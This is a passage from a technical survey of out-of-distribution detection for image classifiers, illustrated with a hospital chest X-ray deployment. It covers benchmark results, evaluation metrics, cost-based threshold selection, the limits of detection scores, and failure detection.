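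Separate tuning images matter because a method can learn to recognise one particular set of outliers. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured this with a three-dataset procedure called OD-test. A method learns to separate a familiar dataset from one set of outliers, and is then tested on separating it from a different set. An ordinary two-class network was almost perfect at telling the first two datasets apart. When the third dataset replaced the second, its average accuracy fell to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Two-dataset tests most overestimated the performance of the methods with the most freedom to fit the outliers.

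In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticise several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, for tuning on data from their OOD test sets. They also exclude two once-popular test sets because resizing had left obvious artefacts in the images, which a detector could pick out while ignoring the content. A hospital could make the same mistake by using an OOD test set of knee X-rays that all have a printed caption in one corner.

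### AUROC and AUPR

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD images flagged against the share of ID images flagged at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD image scores higher than a random ID image, so on a small test set it is easy to compute by counting the pairs in which it does.

Suppose five in-distribution chest X-rays have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and four OOD images have scores of 3.5, 6, 8 and 9. Pairing each OOD image with each X-ray gives 20 pairs. The OOD image at 3.5 scores higher than three X-rays, the one at 6 scores higher than four, and the other two score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85.

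AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. A common way to estimate the area is to go down the list from the highest score and average the precision at each OOD image. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85.

The two measures agree in this example only because the groups are almost equal in size. If there were ten chest X-rays at each of the five scores, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but the precisions would be 1/1, 2/2, 3/13 and 4/24, and the AUPR would drop to 0.60. An AUPR from a published test is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform at a hospital where unfamiliar images are much rarer than in the test.

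### FPR@95 and the positive group

AUROC and AUPR average over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. FPR@95 is the false positive rate at a single threshold, and lower values are better. Testers set the threshold so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive group (a 95% true positive rate), then report the share of the negative group that it wrongly labels positive.

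Papers differ on whether they count OOD or ID images as positive. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. Yang, Wang and colleagues counted ID images as positive in the earlier version of the same benchmark, and Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. Under this convention, FPR@95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

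The choice can change the number greatly. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

| Positive group | Threshold | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | −0.29, which 95% of OOD images exceed | 61% of ID images flagged |
| ID | 1.64, which 95% of ID images stay below | 25% of OOD images accepted |

The AUROC is 0.91 under both conventions, as long as testers reverse the sign of the score when they swap the labels. AUPR depends on the convention. FPR@95 with ID as positive is closer to what a hospital can do, because the hospital can set that threshold from familiar images alone. To set a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, it would need a sample of them, and the 95% would hold only for images like those in the sample.

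### The OpenOOD v1.5 results

OpenOOD v1.5 is the usual reference point for comparing detectors, although its results date from 2023. Zhang and colleagues ran nearly 40 methods under one protocol. Their largest test uses ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, with 45,000 ID test images. The near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-checked images. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist (nature photographs), a set of textures, and OpenImage-O (a selection from a large public photograph collection).

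The table gives AUROCs for some of the post-hoc scores. The classifiers are convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes. The table includes ASH because it did best on ImageNet. ASH removes a large share of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest before the network computes the logits.

| Score | ImageNet near-OOD | ImageNet far-OOD | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD |
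|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Maximum logit | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ReAct | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

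No method is best on every benchmark. ASH has the best ImageNet results in the table but the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score is among the best on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on ImageNet near-OOD images. Moving from maximum softmax probability to ASH raises the ImageNet far-OOD result from 0.85 to 0.96, but the near-OOD result only from 0.76 to 0.78. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the near-OOD gain is smaller partly because researchers had mostly developed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

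However, the gap between near and far on ImageNet comes partly from how the datasets were grouped. ImageNet has so many varied classes that Zhang and colleagues could not easily decide by content which datasets were near, so they grouped them by how well detectors did. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they grouped by content, and the pattern is weaker. On CIFAR-100, maximum softmax probability did slightly better on near-OOD images (0.80) than on far-OOD ones (0.78). A hospital should not assume that a detector will handle an image well just because a person finds it obviously different.

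Changes to training helped in some cases. AugMix, which mixes altered copies of an image with the original during training, raised the ImageNet near-OOD result for ASH from 0.78 to 0.82, the best in the benchmark. Outlier exposure gave the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, 0.88, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and one of the test sets. Several methods that used no outliers did better than it on far-OOD images, which were unlike its training outliers. Most of the training methods also lowered accuracy on the known classes, usually by less than one percentage point.

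### Familiar classes under new conditions

The standard test compares unfamiliar classes with ID images that look much like the training data, so it cannot show whether a detector would also flag familiar diagnoses from the new scanner. Full-spectrum detection tests this by adding images of known classes under new conditions to the ID group. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions, images in other styles such as drawings, and a new sample of photographs collected in a similar way to the original dataset. A blurred photograph of a dog then counts as ID, so a detector is wrong if it ranks that photograph as more unusual than one of an object from an unknown class.

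Most methods lost more than 0.10 in near-OOD AUROC compared with the standard test. Maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on near-OOD images and from 0.85 to 0.72 on far-OOD images. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least, but it started at only 0.73 and fell to 0.66. AugMix combined with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, had the best near-OOD result, 0.70. The detectors were evidently responding to blur and style as well as to content, which the standard test would not have shown.

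Zhang and colleagues argue that a detector should accept the shifted images because a person would still recognise them. That is a reasonable way to judge the images, but it doesn't account for the classifier's errors. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary ID images to 54% on the full-spectrum ones, so it would mislabel nearly half of the images that the test requires the detector to accept. A radiologist would presumably want to see those. The hospital could avoid the problem by counting false alarms only among new-scanner images that the classifier labels correctly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) uses a similar rule, comparing OOD images only with ID images that the classifier labelled correctly.

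### Architecture and training

Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that ASH and ReAct did much worse on transformers than on ResNet-50, and that relative Mahalanobis did better. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate on ImageNet but had no clear advantage in detection. Differences are larger in later benchmarks. In their tests for CORE, Yang and colleagues compared 17 scores on five combinations of network and dataset. The table shows average AUROCs for four of those combinations. ViT and Swin are transformers.

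| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT, ImageNet | Swin, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Maximum logit | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| ReAct | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| ASH | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
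| CORE | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

ASH had an AUROC of 0.37 on the ViT, which is worse than guessing. It usually ranked an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one. A team that chose ASH for its results on ResNet-50 and then switched to the newer ViT would have had a detector that did harm. Normalising the features raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on ResNet-50 from 0.64 to 0.83. Maximum softmax probability and maximum logit were never the best, but neither did very badly on any of the networks.

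Yang and colleagues were testing their own method, CORE, and one of their choices helped it. On ImageNet, they used only about 1% of the training images for every method that needs them. That is enough for CORE but not for the nearest-neighbour score, whose AUROC on the ViT rose from 0.45 to 0.78 with the full training set. With all the data, CORE still beat Mahalanobis++, but by less. On CIFAR-100, another combined score, ComboOOD, clearly beat CORE, with 0.88 against 0.82 on the ResNet-18.

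Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the training method as well as the network. They compared 22 scores on four datasets of small images, and grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. In each case they looked for groups of top scores that were statistically tied. On a convolutional network, energy and maximum logit were most consistently in the top group for near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to the boundaries between classes, did best on more distant images. On a fine-tuned ViT, the best scores for distant images were mostly ones that, like ViM, use a residual of the features.

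Using only two categories, near and far, would have hidden part of this. With CIFAR-100 and the ViT, that split left eight scores tied for the lead on far images. Separating out the middle group gave one leader for the middle images and two different leaders for the far images. The training method also mattered. Deep Gamblers, which trains the network with a loss modelled on betting, brought Mahalanobis distance into leading groups that other scores otherwise dominated. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, all trained on ImageNet but with different training recipes. No detector was best for every recipe.

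Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which scores suit a network without the need to collect OOD images. Their predictor uses how tightly the training features cluster around their class means and how closely those means line up with the final layer's weights. They fitted it on one convolutional network and applied it to another, and it picked a shortlist of about eight scores for each model. The best score on the shortlist came closer to the best available than the strongest single fixed choice did, cutting the shortfall by 55 to 80%. But part of that advantage comes from having eight tries, and on ImageNet models and fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For now, a team has to test its candidate scores on the network it will release, and repeat the test if it retrains that network.

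### How hard the test images are

The same detector can look excellent or poor depending on the OOD images used to test it. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a particularly difficult test set from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators examined each of these images again, using image search and descriptions written by a language model, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 962 showed a known class and could not decide on 980. The remaining 655 became the test set. One of them shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

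Such images are hard because people had already mistaken them for a known class. They also come from the same source as the ID images. Other test sets use photographs from other sources, so a detector may be able to separate them from the ID images by differences in how people collected or took them.

With ID counted as positive, the table shows the best FPR@95 that any of 21 scores reached with the same strong classifier, EVA02-L.

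| OOD test set | Images | Lowest FPR@95 | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | 5.8% | 0.988 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The last two sets are about equally hard by AUROC, with Fi-ImageNet-1k slightly easier, but by FPR@95 Fi-ImageNet-1k is harder by nearly 17 percentage points. The two metrics differ because FPR@95 depends on how the scores overlap near the threshold, which AUROC can hide by averaging over all thresholds. The figures are also somewhat optimistic for every set, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score after seeing its test results.

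The best ImageNet-trained classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried still accepted 64.4% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. Models that compare images with text did better when they also compared each image with names of similar classes outside ImageNet, which a language model had suggested. The best of them accepted about 51%. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar classes, one model accepted only 6%, so its features did distinguish the images. But a hospital could use this approach only for unfamiliar findings that a person or program had named in advance.

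With 655 images, chance variation is small compared with the 17-point gap. The standard error of an observed share p among n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives a 95% margin of at most 3.9 percentage points here. A hospital with only 100 OOD images, of which its detector catches 80, has a margin of about 8 points either way. Like the margin on held-out accuracy, these margins cover only chance variation. Results for knees and newborns could differ by much more, so the team should report each OOD set separately.

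### From a threshold to a number of alarms

Suppose the chest X-ray system receives 10,000 images, of which 9,900 are ID and 100 are OOD. The team has set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of ID images, and at that threshold it flags 80% of OOD images like these.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| ID | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

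The radiologists get 575 alarms, and 80 of them, or 14%, are right. Most of the alarms are false although the detector flags only one familiar image in 20, because there are 99 times as many familiar images as unfamiliar ones. If π is the share of OOD images among all inputs, the share of alarms that are right is

precision = π × (share of OOD flagged) / [π × (share of OOD flagged) + (1 − π) × (share of ID flagged)]

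The same detector with the same threshold gives very different results as π changes:

| OOD share of inputs | Alarms per 10,000 images | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 94% |
| 10% | 1,250 | 64% |
| 1% | 575 | 14% |
| 0.1% | about 508 | 1.6% |

Shafaei and colleagues tested with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images to compare methods fairly. They left it to the detector's users to account for the real proportions and the risks. A hospital that assumed such a test predicted its own results would expect 94% of its alarms to be right.

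The hospital probably does not know π before launch, but it can still predict most of the workload if unfamiliar images are rare. Nearly all the alarms then come from familiar images, and the team can use held-out images to measure how often familiar images trigger an alarm. It would have to measure this rate again at the fourth hospital, where the new scanner could raise the scores of familiar images and push many more of them over the threshold.

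### Costs and the choice of threshold

Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what the alarms and the misses cost. Let R be the cost of referring an image, mainly the radiologist's time, and M the cost of letting an OOD image through to be labelled automatically. Assume that the radiologist handles a referred image correctly, and leave aside the classifier's ordinary mistakes on familiar images. If an image with a given score has a probability p of being OOD, referring it costs R and not referring it costs p × M on average. The team should therefore refer the image when

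p > R / M

If a missed image costs 50 times as much as a referral, the team should refer every image that has more than a 2% chance of being OOD. A detection score is not itself such a probability. The team can estimate the probabilities from labelled images, correcting for the share of OOD images it expects in use, or it can compare the total cost at several thresholds:

total cost = R × (number of alarms) + M × (number of OOD images missed)

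Suppose the hospital considers three thresholds for the same 10,000 images, with R set to 1.

| Threshold | ID flagged | OOD flagged | Alarms | Missed | Cost if M = 10 | Cost if M = 50 | Cost if M = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 50% | 149 | 50 | 649 | 2,649 | 10,149 |
| Middle | 5% | 80% | 575 | 20 | 775 | 1,575 | 4,575 |
| Low | 20% | 95% | 2,075 | 5 | 2,125 | 2,325 | 3,075 |

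The high threshold is best when a miss is 10 times as bad as a referral, the middle one when it is 50 times as bad, and the low one when it is 200 times as bad. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 426 alarms and catches 30 more OOD images, or about 14 extra referrals for each extra catch. Moving from the middle to the low one adds 100 referrals for each extra catch. The hospital should lower the threshold as long as a miss is worse than the extra referrals needed to prevent it. This decision depends on the added alarms, so the share of all alarms that are correct, 14%, can mislead. Only about 7% of the alarms added by moving from the high threshold to the middle one are correct.

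The harm from each kind of error is hard to quantify exactly. A knee X-ray labelled "normal" may do little harm if a doctor notices the mistake at once, while a newborn's X-ray labelled "normal" could delay treatment. The team can use separate values of M for different kinds of unfamiliar image, and check whether the best threshold stays the same over a plausible range. Staffing can also limit the choice. If the radiologists can take only 150 referrals per 10,000 images, the team cannot use the middle or low threshold, however harmful a miss would be.

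The threshold can also affect which score is best. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) found that the best detection method for internet traffic classifiers changed with the share of inputs the system rejected. Raising that share from 10% to 30% improved the detection of unfamiliar traffic by up to 60%, while false detections could rise by less than 10%. That may be a good trade-off for network traffic, which a system can set aside as "other". In the hospital example, flagging even 5 percentage points more of the familiar images would mean another 495 referrals. The team should therefore compare scores at the referral rate it can handle, and use AUROC only to narrow the choice.

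A curve through the three thresholds in the last table has an AUROC of about 0.94, far better than any near-OOD result for ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. If the 100 unfamiliar images were instead as hard to detect as those in Fi-ImageNet-1k, a detector that matched the best result there for an ImageNet-trained classifier would catch about 36 of them when set to flag 5% of familiar images. The radiologists would still get 531 alarms, about 7% of them correct, and the other 64 unfamiliar images would be labelled automatically.

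## Inputs that detection scores miss

A detector that misses 64 of 100 unfamiliar images may need more than a better score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better score will not solve the problem if it comes from a classifier that has only learned to tell its own classes apart.

### What the scores measure

The hospital wants to know how probable it is that an image x comes from outside the training distribution. Let π again be the share of OOD images among all inputs, p_in(x) the probability density of x among familiar images, and p_out(x) its density among unfamiliar ones. Bayes' rule then gives

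P(OOD | x) = π × p_out(x) / [π × p_out(x) + (1 − π) × p_in(x)]

Scores computed from the logits roughly measure the classifier's confidence in its label. Distance scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Neither estimates P(OOD | x), the probability that a given image is out of distribution, and they work only when unfamiliar images produce low confidence or unusual features, respectively.

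Training does not require a classifier to give unfamiliar inputs different features from those of the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because dogs share most of the features that separate cats from vehicles. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

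A good model of p_in(x) would not be enough either, because the formula also contains p_out(x). In a one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar values treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC is 0.86. A wrong model, centred far to the left of both groups, ranks larger values as more unusual and reaches 0.92, the best possible here. On real features, the researchers replaced the covariance in the Mahalanobis score step by step with one that ignores how the features vary, and the model likewise detected unfamiliar images better as it fitted familiar ones worse.

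*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* cites theorems showing that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can learn from familiar data alone to detect every kind of OOD input reliably. A hospital therefore has to make some assumption about the inputs it will receive, even if only by choosing a score.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

Li and colleagues tested how much a better detection score could help by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to separate the features of ID images from those of OOD images. Real detectors don't have those labels. The study used four networks trained on ImageNet and three OOD sets. The hardest set was ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate these photographs from ID images, and the researchers call its shortfall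 from a perfect AUROC irreducible error.

"Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a detector with a curved boundary might beat a linear oracle. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, checked this by training a small neural network alongside the linear oracle. Their AUROCs differed by only 0.023 on average. On three of the five tasks, the linear oracle performed at chance, so a new score for the same features would be unlikely to help. On the other two, its AUROC was 0.60, about 0.08 above the average detector's.

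Even when the features contain the difference between ID and OOD inputs, other, irrelevant features may make it hard to detect. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to ID and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

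A team could not choose these directions before release, because the choice requires OOD images. The directions also did not transfer from one kind of image to another. On one transformer, the 32 that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection of textures and nature photographs considerably worse. Relative Mahalanobis and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, but they brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

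*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a similar gap in 19 settings with documents, text and images. A linear probe trained with labels separated the unfamiliar class with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that worked without labels matched it. The gap was widest for a newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the probe reached 0.88 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

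Some bad results, however, occur simply because the test counts familiar inputs as OOD. Balachandran first noticed this when a detector for scanned documents scored 0.326, far below chance. The test counted memos as OOD, but the classifier's training data and the detector's familiar data both included them. After he removed memos from both and retrained the classifier, the same detector scored 0.911. A team that sees a result below chance should check for this mistake before concluding that the detection score is at fault.

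### Confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers

Scores based on logits fail in two ways. A network can label an unfamiliar image with high confidence, as in another small experiment by Li and colleagues, where a network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. It can also assign low confidence to a familiar image because more than one label is reasonable, as with the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects with their own classes. The tested scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

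Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, maximum softmax probability accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images when the threshold accepted 95% of in-distribution images. The largest network, a transformer trained with self-supervision on a very large image collection, still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD. The language model BART, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was right on 96% of in-distribution sentence pairs. A threshold that accepted 95% of these pairs also accepted at least 95% of pairs written about image captions, a source absent from BART's training data.

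### Proposed repairs

Li and colleagues tested **outlier exposure** on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It improved the detection of most unfamiliar classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the training outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes under new conditions, such as corrupted photographs or photographs from another source. OpenOOD v1.5 reported a much smaller loss of accuracy on ordinary test images for most training methods. At a hospital with a new scanner, the larger loss would apply to nearly every image.

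An extra class for "anything else" also depends heavily on the examples used to train it. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but often left out hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

**Ensembles** and related Bayesian methods measure how uncertain the network's weights remain given the training data. This uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited chest X-rays it would vanish, even though people would still submit knee X-rays. To illustrate this, Li and colleagues fitted a Bayesian final layer to fixed features, and detection got worse as they added familiar data. The experiment is weaker evidence against full ensembles, because their members learn their own features and may disagree as a result.

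Larger networks learn more varied features, which helps detection. But the largest one tested still had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, and a wide gap remained between the best available score and the oracle. Among 54 networks, detection improved fairly steadily with accuracy up to about 75%, after which pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl and colleagues found no reliable link between accuracy and detection among 56 networks, all ResNet-50s.

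### Objects that do not resemble the region of interest

The dogs were hard to detect because they resembled cats, which fits the usual assumption that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the opposite holds. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit.

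The main test used a classifier that labels skin lesions as malignant or benign, trained on photographs without ink marks or colour charts. Each OOD image contained one of these objects. The researchers compared objects similar in colour to a lesion, such as red ink, with green, purple or black ones. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink. For the nearest-neighbour score, the AUROC was about 0.86 for red ink and 0.70 for the dissimilar colours.

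They repeated the comparison with 40 detection methods in 3,795 settings, across seven benchmarks and three network architectures. On the real skin images, dissimilar colours reduced AUROC by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on internal features and 1.5 for methods based mainly on the classifier's output. Despite the smaller drop, output scores are not a better choice. With colour charts, the feature-based nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of about 0.91 for both groups of colours, while maximum softmax probability was below 0.60 for both.

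Red and black objects might differ in other ways, such as size or position. To rule this out, Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts digitally, turning red ones black and giving black ones the average colour of a lesion. Most detection methods still did worse on the versions whose colour was less like a lesion's.

In an experiment on chest X-rays, researchers trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts, which are bright on an X-ray. The OOD images had a small square covering 1% of the picture. The Mahalanobis AUROC fell by an average of 6.31% as the square went from bright to dark. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new classifiers, dark squares became easier to detect, and AUROC fell by 4.28% as the square went from dark to bright. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on what the classifier learned to detect, and not just on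 some squares being easier to see. The researchers outlined the region of interest (the heart or the lesion) themselves, so they did not directly measure what each network used.

They suggest that the feature-based scores may miss a large change in colour if colour varies widely among the training images, because the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which those images vary a lot. In the skin classifier, the directions that best distinguished the artefact colours did tend to have high variance, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.47, so this probably explains only part of the effect.

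Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several scores. Anthony and colleagues found those directions with colour charts and tested their removal on ink, so the method transferred between two kinds of object, whereas the directions that Li and colleagues selected did not. Anthony and colleagues' method still needs OOD images to set up. Random colour changes during training had mixed effects, and strong ones reduced ordinary accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

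Testing with bright metal markers could lead the chest X-ray team to overestimate how well the detector finds dark artefacts. The team should vary the brightness and position of the test objects and report the results separately.

### Catching errors instead of novelty

A hospital may not need to detect every novel image. Wrong labels harm patients, but accepting an unusual X-ray does no damage if the classifier diagnoses it correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most papers on OOD detection give preventing errors as their purpose, yet test whether a score can be used to tell where an image came from.

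Failure detection tests for errors directly. Each image is labelled 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and a good score ranks the failures as most suspicious. These labels also work when "OOD" is hard to define. Jaeger and colleagues describe a classifier that separates apes from bears and receives a kind of ape missing from its training data. It is debatable whether the image is an outlier, but "bear" is clearly the wrong answer. An image from an unknown class always counts as a failure, because every available answer is wrong.

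Selective prediction uses a detection score to decide which inputs the classifier should answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage.

Suppose the hospital tests ten images. Nine are chest X-rays, two of which the classifier mislabels, and one shows a knee. The table adds images one at a time, starting with the least suspicious, under each of two scores.

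| Images answered | Next image by confidence | Risk | Next image by feature distance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0% | Correct | 0% |
| 2 | Correct | 0% | Wrong | 50% |
| 3 | Correct | 0% | Correct | 33% |
| 4 | Knee | 25% | Correct | 25% |
| 5 | Correct | 20% | Correct | 20% |
| 6 | Correct | 17% | Wrong | 33% |
| 7 | Correct | 14% | Correct | 29% |
| 8 | Wrong | 25% | Correct | 25% |
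| 9 | Correct | 22% | Correct | 22% |
| 10 | Wrong | 30% | Knee | 30% |

Feature distance ranks the knee as the most unusual image, which gives it a perfect AUROC of 1 for OOD detection, compared with 0.33 for confidence. But if the radiologists can take three of the ten images, selecting them by confidence leaves one error among the seven answers, while selecting them by distance leaves two. Confidence also has the lower, and therefore better, area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all ten rows. Its AURC is 0.15, compared with 0.27 for distance. With more knees and fewer mislabelled chest X-rays, distance could do better than confidence on these measures.

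Jaeger and colleagues compared scores in this way on six image collections, using ordinary test images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The table shows some of their AURCs for a transformer.

| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
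| CIFAR-100, new varieties of known classes | 0.070 | 0.086 | 0.158 |
| Tissue slides under new conditions | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-100, with new classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.226 | 0.219 |

No method beat the softmax baselines across the whole range. Scores designed for OOD detection led mainly when the images came from new classes, and the Mahalanobis distance did badly on new varieties of known classes. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned for OOD detection are generally worse at finding a classifier's errors.

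Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many very high softmax confidences to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On one collection, this lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.94 to 0.89. Computing the softmax in 64-bit precision avoids the problem.

### Two scores with two thresholds

The example suggests using both scores, since confidence flagged the mislabelled chest X-rays and distance flagged the knee. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this by accepting an image only if it passes one threshold for familiarity and another for confidence. They count every accepted image that is OOD or has the wrong label as an error. Coverage is the share of ID images accepted, so OOD images affect only the risk.

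On ImageNet, confidence alone had an AURC of 0.241 with near-OOD images mixed in and 0.098 with far-OOD images. Energy alone did much worse, at 0.356 and 0.214. Adding the Mahalanobis score to confidence lowered confidence's AURC by about 6% for near-OOD, to 0.226, and by about 21% for far-OOD, to 0.077.

These gains are biased upwards because the calculation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds, so two thresholds can never do worse than one. In a smaller experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds on CIFAR-10 photographs and applied them to handwritten digits. They measured the result with the F1 score, which balances the share of accepted images that the system labels correctly against the share of all ID images that it accepts and labels correctly. Two thresholds scored 0.260, against 0.244 for confidence alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have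 scored 0.319. The second score still helped, but most of the possible gain depended on knowing which unfamiliar images to expect.

### How much of the criticism remains

Some of the objections are weaker if the aim is to catch errors. A photograph with several objects may be familiar but easy to mislabel, so sending it to a person can be the right decision. The sentence pairs that BART accepted use the same three labels as its training data, so it may have labelled some of them correctly. Counting every accepted pair as a detection failure doesn't measure how many BART labelled wrongly.

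*MOOD* gives the reply some further support. In its materials tests, detectors did better in settings where the model's errors on OOD inputs were larger relative to its ordinary errors. A low AUROC may therefore sometimes mean that the model handles the new inputs well, but the team would need correct labels to confirm this.

The objection about unknown classes still holds in full. A dog labelled "cat" is an error under either aim, and if its features are the same as a cat's, no score computed from those features can detect the error. Adding a second score gives only small gains on near-OOD inputs, as we would expect if this problem is common. Most of the 2026 work refines the argument of Li, Lu and colleagues on this point.

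In the ink study, accuracy on the skin images dropped by about 20 percentage points with purple ink and 9 with black, so some of the objects that detectors tended to miss caused errors. But Anthony and colleagues measured whether the scores detected the ink, not the lesions that the classifier mislabelled, so it is unknown how many errors would get past a confidence threshold.

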